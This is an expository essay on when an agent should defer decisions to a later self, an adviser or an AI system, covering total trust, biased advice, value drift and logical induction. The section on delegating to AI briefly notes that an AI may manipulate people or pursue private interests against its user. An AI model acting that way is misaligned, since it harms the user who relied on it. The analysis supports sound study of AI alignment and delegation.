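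A bookmaker could exploit an agent whose later self fails this test. In the opening example, the bookmaker could sell the agent an even bet of 10 that stands only if the check returns "no". The bet is worth 1 to the agent, so the agent would pay 0.5 for it. If the check returns "no", the later self has a credence of 0.21 and would give the bet back for nothing. If the check returns "yes", the bet lapses. The agent loses 0.5 either way. Dorst and colleagues show how to construct a pair of bets like this whenever total trust fails.

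Trusting the decider's credence in every claim is not enough to justify deferring. In a counterexample from the same paper, the agent passes a version of the test for every claim, including claims conditional on others, but still should not defer.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected payoff of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of accepting | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Agent's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
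| Decider's credences in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Decider's credences in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Decider's credences in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The decider will accept in every state, and the agent expects to lose by it.

You can also check directly whether a modest decider can earn total trust. Each set of credences the decider might have must be a weighted average of what it would believe on learning that it is the expert and the credences of the others it thinks might be the expert. The agent's credences must also be an average of the decider's possible ones. Kim's 0.9 credence that she is the expert passes, because it is an average of 1, with weight 7/8, and the 0.2 that Lee gives her, with weight 1/8. If Kim gives herself 0.2 and Lee gives her 0.8, she fails, because every average of 1 and 0.8 is at least 0.8.

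Total trust about a quantity also amounts to expecting the decider's estimate to be at least as accurate as one's own on every proper scoring rule. Doing better on one popular measure is not enough. In a simplified version of another example in the paper, the agent's credence in a storm is 0.2, and a forecaster will announce 1 if a storm is coming and 0.4 if not. The agent expects a squared error of 0.128 from the forecaster and 0.16 from itself. Yet the forecaster will always buy a ticket that costs 0.3 and pays 1 in a storm, so the agent expects to lose 0.1 by letting the forecaster decide.

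### Trust about a single question

Most deciders deserve trust about some subjects and not others. If a decider is certain of its own credences, total trust about everything is equivalent to Reflection. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust about a single question is weaker than Reflection, even when the decider has that certainty.

Suppose a forecaster called Alice always announces a 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% chance of rain, and the agent expects this pattern over 100 days:

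| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 25% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Reflection fails because the agent's credence in rain should be 0.70, not 0.75, when Alice announces 75%. But it rains on 36 of the 48 days when she announces at least 75%, which is exactly 75%, and on 12 of the 52 days when she announces at most 25%, which is about 23%. The agent therefore totally trusts her about rain.

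Suppose a ticket costs 0.72 and pays 1 if it rains. It rains on only 48 days in 100, so the agent would not buy the ticket on its own. Alice would buy it after a forecast of 75% or 100%, for an average gain of 0.0144. If the agent heard the forecast and chose for itself, it would buy only at 100%, for an average gain of 0.0224. So the agent does better by letting Alice decide than by deciding without her forecast, and better still by hearing her forecast and deciding for itself.

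The agent can safely leave a decision to Alice only if it depends solely on whether it rains. Suppose someone offers the 0.72 ticket with a refund unless her forecast is exactly 75%, so that the decision also depends on her forecast. Alice would accept whenever her forecast is 75%, and the agent would expect to lose 0.02 each time.

For a question with two possible answers, this kind of trust is enough for deferring, because ticket bets at different prices again cover every decision. For questions in general, Dorst and colleagues conjecture that total trust implies preferring the decider's choices.

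### Later selves that react too little

A later self can also respond too weakly to evidence. Suppose the check in the opening bet is right 90% of the time, but the later self treats it as right only 60% of the time. Its credence will be 0.78 after a "yes" and 0.61 after a "no", so it will accept either way, and deferring is worth 4, the same as accepting now. A Bayesian later self would decline after a "no", so deferring to it would be worth 6.

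Having information is never worse than having none for an agent that underreacts, meaning that its new credence lies between its old one and the correct one. An agent that overreacts can lose any amount if the stakes are high enough. Whitmeyer credits these results to Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023).

An underreacting agent can still do worse with more information than with less. In an example from Whitmeyer, an agent with a credence of 0.5 can take an action that pays 20 if a claim is true and −30 if it is false, so it should act when its credence is above 0.6. The agent moves only halfway from its old credence to the correct one. A coarse signal brings the correct credence to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 3/4 with probability 2/3. When the correct credence is 3/4, the agent moves to 0.625 and acts, so the signal is worth 5.

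A finer signal splits the 3/4 result into 5/8 and 7/8, each with probability 1/3. After the 5/8 result, the agent raises its probability only to about 0.56 and does nothing, although acting would be worth 1.25. The finer signal is therefore worth only about 4.58. Deferring to this agent is better than choosing without any signal, but giving it more time to gather evidence can make its choice worse.

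Whitmeyer asks which updating rules avoid this problem. He mainly considers rules under which the correct Bayesian credences determine the agent's actual ones, whatever the signal. Of these rules, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision problem.

Some rules other than Bayes' rule qualify if extra information only has to do no harm. With two states, for example, an agent can update correctly but keep its credence between 0.05 and 0.95. With three or more states, the only other continuous rule that qualifies is to hold the same belief whatever the evidence. Bayes' rule is also not unique if the distortion can depend on the whole signal. In Whitmeyer's counterexample, the limits on the agent's credence loosen as the signal becomes more informative.

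The requirement is also weaker if the agent knows which decision its later self will face. More information is then harmless if the later self chooses as a Bayesian would after removing some of the options. The later self's credences can be badly wrong as long as they lead to those choices.

### Holding the facts without connecting them

In all of these models, a decider can calculate at once what its credences imply for each option. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, model someone who has all the relevant facts but can combine only a few at a time. Their example is Mr. Green, who must choose whether to realize a capital gain of $400,000 this year or next. His other income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. The ordinary tax is 30% of income plus 15% of the gain. The minimum tax is 25% of combined income and gain above a $100,000 exemption. Each year he pays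 whichever tax is larger.

| He sells | Tax this year | Tax next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| this year | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| next year | $30,000 | $125,000 | $155,000 |

He should wait, and everything he needs to know this is in front of him. But the answer depends on eleven separate facts, counting each figure and each rule. In the model, he can draw on at most $L$ facts at once. Each step replaces up to $L$ facts with a single conclusion, so it reduces the number he has to keep track of by up to $L - 1$. If a conclusion depends on $s$ facts, with $s$ and $L$ both at least 2, the fewest steps he needs is

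$$\left\lceil \frac{s-1}{L-1} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Mr. Green needs ten steps if he can combine two facts at a time and three if he can combine five. Psychologists have put the number of items a person can hold in mind at about seven (Miller, 1956) or closer to four (Cowan, 2001), which would mean two steps or four.

The formula assumes that he can form any intermediate concept he needs. If he lacks a concept such as "the amount subject to the minimum tax", he may be unable to reach some conclusions however long he thinks. With only the basic figures and rules, he has to combine five facts at once to work out this year's tax if he sells now. Three more concepts would let him combine at most three facts at a time, but he would need seven steps instead of four.

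People who can't finish such a calculation may guess from the facts they have in mind. Mr. Green might notice that the ordinary tax on the gain is 15% in either year, conclude that timing doesn't matter, and sell now, which costs him $5,000. In the model, an agent accepts a conclusion when it fits closely enough with the facts the agent has in mind.

Akerlof and colleagues give another example, in which Mr. Stitch rates two suits from 1 to 10 on price and quality. The first scores 10 and 3, and the second scores 2 and 8. The first has the higher total, but he can consider only two ratings at a time. If he compares prices, the first suit's total is at least as high as the second's in 99 of the 100 possible combinations of quality ratings. If he compares quality, the second suit's total is at least as high in 90 of the 100 combinations of price ratings. With a strict standard for how many combinations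 are enough, he reaches no conclusion. With a moderate one, he can choose only the first suit, and with a loose one, his choice depends on which ratings he happens to compare.

These mistakes can consistently favor one option. If one or two facts make the benefits of selling early clear, but the costs emerge only from many, someone like Mr. Green will tend to sell too early. The evidence for this account is the model's fit with known patterns, such as people struggling to choose among many options, rather than a new experiment. Still, it gives an agent a reason to ask whether its later self can combine the facts it waits to collect.

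### Signs that a later self will fail

The most direct evidence is the later self's record on similar questions. The agent can count how many of the claims to which the later self gave a credence of at least 0.9 were true. If far fewer than 90% were, the later self probably overreacts. The agent can run the matching count on claims with low credences. Each count should include every claim above or below a threshold, rather than only those at one credence, because Alice would fail a check of her 75% forecasts alone even though she is a safe choice for bets on rain.

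A predictable shift in credence is another sign that the later self may use its information badly. In the opening bet, the later self's credence will be 0.95 with probability 0.54 and 0.21 with probability 0.46. The average is about 0.61, but the agent's credence is 0.7. If the later self is certain of its own credences, this difference means that Reflection fails, so there is some decision the agent should not leave to it. A matching average doesn't prove that the later self is sound. When Kim and Lee each favour the other, the better judge's average credence that Kim is better is 0.5, the same as the agent's, yet the better judge always bets wrongly. A mismatch can be harmless if the deciders are modest. When Kim and Lee are confident in themselves, the average is 0.55, and the agent still does well to defer.

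Total trust also fails when a decider is certain of a claim but not certain that the expert is certain of it. A later self that may lose track of the date or forget its evidence is easier to help, because the agent can leave it a dated note with the agent's credence and reasons. If the later self overreacts to one kind of information, the agent can hide that information, as Neth would by grading papers without names.

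A later self may have the facts but fail to connect them. The agent can test for this by checking whether its answer changes when it sees the same facts in a different order. In the model of Akerlof and colleagues, an agent that guesses from partial evidence tends to keep its first interpretation. If the order does change the answer, the agent can break the problem into steps and write down each intermediate result, so that its later self never has to combine more than a few facts at once.

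## Deferring to a decider with other values or other options

Total trust guarantees a good choice only when the decider wants what the agent wants. A well-informed decider with other aims may use its information to get something the agent would have rejected. People often defer anyway. For example, an investor may leave decisions to an adviser who earns a commission on them. Whether that makes sense depends on how much more the adviser knows and how far her aims differ from the investor's.

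### How much difference in aims to accept

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through a standard model of this choice. An investor decides how much to put into a fund. The right amount, $x$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in units of, say, ten thousand dollars. The investor's loss is the squared distance between the amount invested and $x$. An adviser knows $x$ exactly but would like the investment to be $x + b$, where $b$ is her bias.

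An investor who decides alone should choose 1/2, the middle of the range, and can expect a loss of

$$\int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

If the investor defers, the adviser invests $x + b$, and the loss is $b^2$ whatever $x$ turns out to be. Deferring is better when $b^2$ is less than 1/12, the loss from deciding alone, so the bias must be below about 0.289. If the adviser always invests 0.2 too much, the loss is 0.04, which is less than half of 1/12.

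The same reasoning covers an adviser who doesn't know $x$ exactly. If her information leaves a variance of $v$, the expected loss from deferring is $v + b^2$, so the investor should defer when $v$ is below the investor's own variance by more than $b^2$. An investor who already knows a lot should accept less bias. Someone who can place $x$ within a range of width 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.021 when deciding alone, and should defer to a fully informed adviser only if her bias is below 0.144.

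When the adviser's bias $b$ is unknown, the expected loss from deferring to her is the average of $b^2$. If she is equally likely to invest 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little, her bias averages zero, but the expected loss is still 0.09, so the investor should decide alone.

### Asking for advice instead

The investor could also ask for the adviser's opinion and then choose. In this model, that is worse than deferring, because the adviser has a reason to distort her report. Suppose she always reported $x$ truthfully and the investor always acted on the report. If $x$ were 0.4, she could get exactly the investment she wanted by reporting $0.4 + b$, so she would stop telling the truth (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*).

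Rough statements can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can truthfully report whether $x$ is above or below 0.3. The investor then chooses the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". When $x$ is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants an investment of 0.4, which is equally far from both. She prefers 0.15 for any lower $x$ and 0.65 for any higher $x$, so she never gains by lying. The investor's expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.01 from deferring.

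An adviser with a smaller bias can distinguish more ranges, each longer than the one below it by $4b$. She can credibly distinguish $n$ ranges if $2n(n-1)b < 1$, and the investor's expected loss is then

$$\frac{1}{12n^2} + \frac{b^2(n^2-1)}{3}.$$

This is more than $b^2$ whenever $n$ is at least 2, so deferring beats any advice that carries information.

| Bias $b$ | Loss from deciding alone | Loss from asking, then deciding | Loss from deferring |
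|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

At a bias of 0.27, the investor should let the adviser decide, even though she can't credibly tell the investor anything. If the investor only asks for advice, the adviser holds information back because she expects the investor to use it for the investor's own ends. An investor who defers commits to accepting the adviser's decision, so that decision reflects everything she knows.

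Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, provided the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the delegator worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

The result depends on the details of the model. In one of Wolitzky's examples, $x$ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. An adviser with a bias $b$ below 1/8 will then tell the truth, because even the smallest lie would move the investment further from what she wants. Asking her leads to no loss, while deferring to her leads to a loss of $b^2$. *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (Dominguez Martinez and Sloof, 2016) lists other cases where asking for advice may be better than deferring, such as when the adviser's bias is uncertain or the person asking has private information.

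They also ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager had to pick one of three projects and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. The manager's and worker's interests agreed in three of the situations and conflicted in the fourth. Workers sent more informative messages than the standard prediction implied, and neither a dislike of lying nor gullible managers seemed to explain it. The behaviour broadly fitted an equilibrium in which people sometimes choose at random and asking for advice beats even the best form of delegation.

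An agent usually can't ask its own later self for advice in this way, because by the time the later self knows the answer, the earlier self is no longer there to choose. The agent therefore has to compare deferring with deciding now.

### Deferring every decision or only some

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. Their answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how close its values are to the user's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to. Models like Ottaviani's usually treat the bias as known, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI systems. In their framework, the agent is uncertain about the decider's beliefs and values.

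They first ask when an agent should be willing to leave every possible decision to the decider. Assuming the decider is certain of its own profile, they prove that the agent should do so exactly when, for every profile the decider might have, a decider with that profile prefers one act to another whenever the agent would on learning the profile. It follows that if a decider with a given profile thinks one event more likely than another, the agent must think it at least as likely on learning that profile. The theorem also requires a wide range of acts, including any combination that does one thing if an event occurs and another if it doesn't.

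The proof uses these combinations. Suppose the agent would prefer act $a$ after learning the decider's profile, but a decider with that profile would choose $b$.

1. Construct two contracts. If the decider has this profile, one contract delivers $a$ and the other delivers $b$. If it has any other profile, both deliver the same third act.
2. A decider with this profile picks the contract that delivers $b$, because it is certain of its own profile.
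3. If the decider has another profile, its choice makes no difference.
4. The agent therefore expects to do better by choosing the first contract itself, so there is a decision it should not leave to the decider.

A single disagreement is enough to fail this test, however small the loss. An AI system could fail because of one contrived contract on which the user would lose a cent. The theorem is a good reason not to hand over every decision in advance, but it doesn't estimate the loss from a particular disagreement.

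Herrmann and colleagues show that the test becomes much easier when the range of decisions is narrow. In their example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price the agent doesn't yet know. The decider's credence will be either 0.6 or 0.4. The agent thinks the decider is far too cautious, because the agent is certain that it will rain if the decider's credence is 0.6 and that it won't if the decider's credence is 0.4.

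The decider always buys at prices below 0.4 and never buys at prices above 0.6, just as the agent would alone. At prices in between, the decider buys only when it is going to rain. At 0.5, for example, deferring is worth 0.25, while deciding alone is worth nothing. Deferring is never worse than deciding alone, although the agent and the decider would still disagree about some tickets. At a price of 0.9, an agent that learned the decider's credence was 0.6 would want to buy, but the decider would decline.

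In that example, the decider shares the agent's values and only its beliefs are off, but a difference in values can be harmless too. Suppose the decider knows for certain whether it will rain but earns a commission of 0.1 on every ticket it buys for the agent. It buys whenever rain is coming. If rain isn't coming, it buys only at prices below 0.1, where the agent would have bought anyway. Deferring is again at least as good as deciding alone at every price, and the same is true of any commission up to 0.5.

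Someone could exploit this decider with a contract like the one in the proof. Suppose a ticket costs 0.05 and comes with a refund unless the decider is certain it won't rain. The decider buys the ticket for the commission even when it knows it won't rain, so the agent expects to lose 0.025. An agent that knows it will face only ordinary tickets can ignore this problem.

When the decider does better than the agent on some problems and worse on others, the agent has to compare averages. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The agent can open it and take what is inside, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening is worth 2 on average, so an agent deciding alone would open it. The decider learns one of the amounts that the box does not contain before choosing. If it shared the agent's values, it would leave the box closed only when it had ruled out the 8,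 and deferring would be worth 2.33 on average.

But this decider also has a private interest in the box. Opening it brings the decider either an extra gain of 4 or an extra cost of 3, with equal probability. The decider always opens the box if it would get the gain, but if it would bear the cost, it opens the box only after ruling out the −5. Deferring is then worth 1.92, so the agent should decide for itself. The decider's better information would have added 0.33, but the difference in aims takes away 0.42.

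Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people can reasonably delegate some decisions to an imperfectly aligned AI system. They assume that the system maximizes expected utility, but acknowledge that real systems may have inconsistent preferences or behave differently in different contexts. They argue that if delegating everything is hard to justify even for an orderly system, it will be harder for an opaque one. This argument supports the warning against delegating everything, but it doesn't help the case for delegating some decisions, because the user has to predict what the system will choose, and inconsistent preferences make that harder.

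### When the decider has other options

Good's theorem assumes that the agent has the same options after waiting as before. A later self may have more money or new skills, and some of today's offers may have expired. Another decider may have options that the agent never had.

To isolate this effect, Herrmann and colleagues describe two people with the same beliefs and values. The first will face one of three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. The second will face one of those three or one of two better boxes, with averages of 2.5 and 5. Each can leave a bad box closed. If every available box is equally likely, the first person expects 0.67 and the second expects 1.9. The first should therefore defer to the second, even for a fee of just under 1.23 or so.

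An agent gains by deferring even to a decider that is trying to harm it if the decider's worst option is better for the agent than the agent's own best option. But deferring can also be dangerous when the decider has options the agent lacks. An AI system may be able to manipulate people in ways its user can't, or may get into high-stakes automated negotiations that the user would never have faced.

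The paper's general formula for comparing deciders with different reach can rank them wrongly. It adds up the losing bets a decider accepts and the winning bets it passes up, then subtracts the winning bets it accepts, so a lower score is better. Suppose one decider accepts winning bets worth 10 and losing bets worth 9.5, for a net gain of 0.5. Another faces the same bets and accepts half of the winning ones and none of the losing ones, for a gain of 5. Their scores are −0.5 and 0, so the decider that earns less ranks higher. Expected payoff, used for the boxes above, avoids this problem.

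### A later self whose values have changed

A later self can differ from the agent in the same ways an adviser can. If it will know $x$ exactly but will want 0.2 more than the agent now does, the loss from deferring is still only 0.04. This calculation treats the change in values purely as an error, but people also change their valuations because they understand their options better. London and Mohseni model this kind of change.

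In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first, each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that they could divide it in different ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, and the baker wants the rind for its zest.

Suppose the arborist values fighting at 4, dividing the orange and getting the seeds at 8, and dividing it and getting the rind at 2. Before distinguishing these two ways of dividing it, the arborist is equally likely to get either part and so values "divide the orange" at 5. Afterwards, the arborist can propose taking the seeds, which suits the baker too, and expects 8.

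In general, suppose reflection splits an option $A$ into two more specific ones, which the agent will value at $u_1$ and $u_2$. Let $q$ be the probability that doing $A$ would have meant doing the first. London and Mohseni's requirement that the present valuation match the expected later one then becomes

$$U_0(A) = E\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big].$$

Let $A$ be the option that looks best now. If this condition holds and the agent thinks $u_1$ and $u_2$ might differ, it expects its best option after free reflection to be worth strictly more than its best option today. This follows because the higher of two different numbers is above any weighted average of them, and after reflection the agent can choose the higher one instead of accepting the average.

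Reflection can also settle a conflict between two values without the agent weighing one against the other. For example, someone may think that criticizing a friend's work would be honest but unkind, and that keeping quiet would be kind but dishonest. Thinking about how to deliver the criticism may turn up a way that is both kinder and more honest than keeping quiet. London and Mohseni prove that this has some chance of happening if the agent doesn't rule out such an option.

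### Telling refined values from corrupted ones

London and Mohseni restrict their result to an agent that specifies more precisely what it already cares about, and set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences. The equation fails when the agent can predict which way its valuation will move on average. Suppose someone values an evening's gambling at 1 but expects to value it at 6 after a month of visiting casinos. If they think the visits will show them something good about gambling that they have missed, they should already value it more highly. Otherwise, the visits would corrupt their values, and they have a reason to stay away.

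The equation can also hold when the change in values is worthless, because it constrains only the average. Suppose an agent values option $A$ at 5 and option $B$ at 4. It could do $A$ in two ways, which it currently values at 5 each and would be equally likely to choose. A drug will change its later self's valuations of these two ways to either 9 and 7 or 3 and 1, with equal probability. The average is still 5, so the equation holds.

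The later self is equally likely to choose a way of doing $A$ that it values at 9 or to choose $B$, which it values at 4. By its own valuations, the average is 6.5, an apparent gain of 1.5. By the agent's present valuations, the agent gets 5 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 4.5, so it loses 0.5 by deferring.

A stricter condition rules this out. It applies Reflection to values instead of beliefs, so the agent must share any valuation that it supposes its later self will have. The arborist meets this condition because someone who already cares about propagating rare trees has reason to accept the higher valuation of the seeds. The agent in the drug example does not, since the fact that a drug will make its later self value an option at 9 gives it no reason to value the option that highly now.

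An agent usually can't check this condition directly, but it can look for signs. A refined valuation should come with a reason that the earlier self can assess, such as that the seeds can grow into new trees. The agent can also write down what it cares about now and later ask someone who hasn't had the same experience whether the new valuation follows from what it wrote. This test isn't conclusive, since a corrupted later self may argue well, and some good reasons may be hard to explain to anyone without the experience.

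The agent can also compare several people who started with similar values and reflected separately. If their valuations now differ widely, much of the change may be noise. Agreement is weaker evidence in favor of the change, because the same advertising or social pressure could have moved them all in the same direction. It also helps to know whether the organizer of the experience profits from the change, as a casino does.

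For small, repeated decisions, the agent can learn from trials. Herrmann and colleagues suggest alternating between deciding and deferring at first, then favouring whichever has produced better results, while still occasionally trying the other. In their preliminary simulations, this procedure settled on the better arrangement when results didn't vary too much. If values may have changed, the agent should set the scoring standard before the trial, because a later self with corrupted values might rate its own choices highly. Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

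An agent that can't tell whether its values will change can still estimate how much change it could tolerate. In the investment model, suppose the later self will know $x$ exactly, and its values are equally likely to stay the same or drift by 0.3. The average loss from deferring is 0.045, which is still less than the loss from deciding now. If the possible drift is 0.5, the average loss from deferring rises to 0.125, and the agent should decide now.

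## Trusting reasoning that you cannot run in advance

The later self in the investment model knew the right amount. More often, a later self has to work out the answer, and the agent has to decide whether to trust a calculation it hasn't done. Blackwell's test doesn't apply directly to computation, though it seems the natural tool.

### Computation as a signal

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd decimal digit of π as an example. The digit is the same in every logically possible state of the world, so a program that computes it correctly returns the same result in every state, and all the rows of its table are identical. Someone with no information could produce the same table by always writing down that digit, so by Blackwell's definition the computation is worthless in every decision problem.

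The agent's credences lead to the same conclusion. As in the bet on the program, ordinary probability theory requires the agent to be certain of the result before it computes anything. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to at least a 1950 book by Good.

Both conclusions are correct for a logically omniscient agent, which already knows everything that follows from what it knows and so has no reason to wait for a calculation. Corfield (2001) argues that a Bayesian account of how mathematicians weigh evidence has to drop the assumption of omniscience. Any account of when it is worth waiting for more thinking has to drop it too.

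The agent can fix this by treating the result as a signal under its own imperfect credences, as it did in the bet on the program. It fills in the table with its own probabilities. Suppose its credence that the digit is even is 0.5, and it thinks a certain program will report this correctly 99 times in 100. If the agent buys a ticket now that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the digit is even, its expected profit is zero. If it runs the program first and buys the ticket only when the program reports "even", its expected profit is 0.245. Blackwell's theorem applies to this table like any other, because the proof doesn't depend on why the agent is uncertain.

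This repair assumes that the agent's credences in the few statements in the table obey the laws of probability, even though its credences as a whole cannot. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, following those laws takes computation. The repair also assumes that the 99% figure carries over from the cases where the agent learned it, but a program that has been right about the first thousand digits may run out of memory long before it reaches the 87,653rd.

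An agent should also be wary of deferring to a later self if someone else decides which theorems that self sees. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, anyone who chooses the order in which a computable Bayesian agent learns theorems can push its credences up and down as often as they like without telling it anything false. This is true even if the agent updates on the fact that a statement is provable instead of on the statement itself.

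### Trust without a forecast

An agent that could predict its later self's answer wouldn't need to defer. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes what it calls the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The principle is that a theory of trust has to allow for an agent that can't predict what the trusted decider will do. Such an agent has to base its trust on general properties of the decider's reasoning.

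Suppose a chess player has three plausible moves, exactly one of which wins. The player can't tell which, and gives each a probability of 1/3. A stronger chess program finds the winning move nine times out of ten in positions like this. The player doesn't know which move the program will choose, but deferring to it wins with probability 0.9, while any move the player picks alone wins with probability 1/3. Once the program has chosen a move, the player should raise the probability that this move wins from 1/3 to 0.9.

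The relevant property here is the program's record. With the digit of π, the agent may have something better, such as a proof that the algorithm always computes the right digit. The agent can then be sure that the later answer will be correct without knowing what it will be.

An agent can't extend this kind of proof to everything its later self will conclude. Löb's theorem implies that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Suppose the agent and its later self reason in the same system. If the agent could prove that everything its later self will prove is true, it could prove every statement, including false ones. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists this obstacle as a problem of "robust delegation", in which an agent hands its goals to a more intelligent successor. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing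 that the obstacle does not arise for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent may still be able to assign high credence to its later self being right.

How much the agent should know about the quality of a later choice is harder to settle. One result in *Understanding Trust* assumes that the agent rates its later choice as highly as if it already knew which option was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The chess player in the example needs to know less, because 0.9 is an average over similar positions, not the value of the move in this one.

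### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a way for an agent to form credences about calculations it hasn't finished. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's credence in the statement is the price of the share. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems, the agent sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

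The traders are computer programs. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A trader is efficient if the number of steps it takes on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

The agent therefore has to notice patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer than $n$ days to run on input $n$. The statement "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" is then easy to write down but slow to verify. If its price on day $n$ kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect \$1, making at least 5 cents each time and never risking more than a dollar. Since no efficient trader can profit like this forever, the price on day $n$ must approach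 \$1 as $n$ grows, even though the proof may be years away.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy starting to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones. If there is no pattern to find, the prices settle at the frequency with which such claims are true. For example, for digits of π too remote to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

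"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets its criterion. Each day, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later credences

Garrabrant and colleagues describe waiting with a deferral function $f$, which sends each day $n$ to a later day $f(n)$. The delay can be one day or grow exponentially, as with $f(n) = 2^n$. The only other condition is that a computer can work out $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$, so that an efficient trader can recognize the later day when it arrives.

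Let $X_n$ be a quantity between 0 and 1, and let $E_n$ be the agent's expectation on day $n$. The first theorem is

$$E_n[X_n] \approx E_n\big[E_{f(n)}[X_n]\big],$$

where $\approx$ means that the difference tends to zero as $n$ grows. The agent's present estimate approaches its present expectation of its later estimate.

A lasting gap would be a mistake because a trader could profit from it. Suppose $X_n$ costs 0.50 today, while a contract that pays whatever $X_n$ will cost on day $f(n)$ sells for 0.60. A trader can buy $X_n$ and sell the contract today, then sell $X_n$ on day $f(n)$ and use the proceeds to settle the contract. The profit is 0.10 whatever the later price, so the gap can't keep coming back.

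Good's proof needs exactly this match between the present estimate and the average later one. But Kim and Lee, who each favoured the other, showed that a match on average isn't enough to make a decider trustworthy. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger version,

$$E_n[X_n \cdot w] \approx E_n\big[E_{f(n)}[X_n]\cdot w\big],$$

in which the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the agent's later credences. If $w$ is close to 1 when the later estimate is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the equation compares only the cases in which the later self will think highly of $X_n$. In those cases, the agent's present estimate should be above 0.7 too.

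The self-trust theorem applies this to a single claim $\phi_n$. Let $w$ rise from 0 to 1 as the later credence passes just above $p$. Then

$$E_n[\phi_n \cdot w] \gtrsim p \cdot E_n[w],$$

where $\phi_n$ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall tends to zero. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give the claim a credence above 0.95, its present credence on that supposition is at least 0.95, even if it now thinks the claim unlikely. The condition has the same form as total trust, except that it is approximate and uses a gradual threshold.

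The threshold has to be gradual because some claims are about the later credence itself. Consider the sentence "on day $f(n)$, my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the agent supposes that its later credence will be 0.5 or more, it should give the sentence a credence close to 0, because the sentence would then be false. A sharp threshold in the theorem would instead require a credence of at least 0.5. With a gradual threshold, the agent can trust its later self in general and still expect to do better on paradoxes like this.

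### No guarantee on a given day

All these theorems describe what happens in the limit. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the agent stays within it, but the theorems put no bound on how late that day comes. An agent that has to choose today can't tell from them whether that day has passed.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no program can compute a deadline for a closely related kind of learning. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin, and output a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of \$1. You could then decide whether any statement $S$ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel.

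1. Look for a proof of $S$. If $S$ is a theorem, this search will eventually find one.
2. Watch the price of $S$ and check whether it misses any of the deadlines. If $S$ isn't a theorem, its price settles somewhere below \$1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of something unprovable. It must therefore miss the deadline for some small enough margin.

One of the searches always ends, so together they would settle whether any given statement is provable. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for a theory strong enough to describe computations, so the program that names deadlines can't exist.

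Demski and colleagues note that the agent's early credences can be almost anything, because the agent hasn't yet had time to make them coherent. A market could set absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the criterion, which forbids only unlimited profits. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

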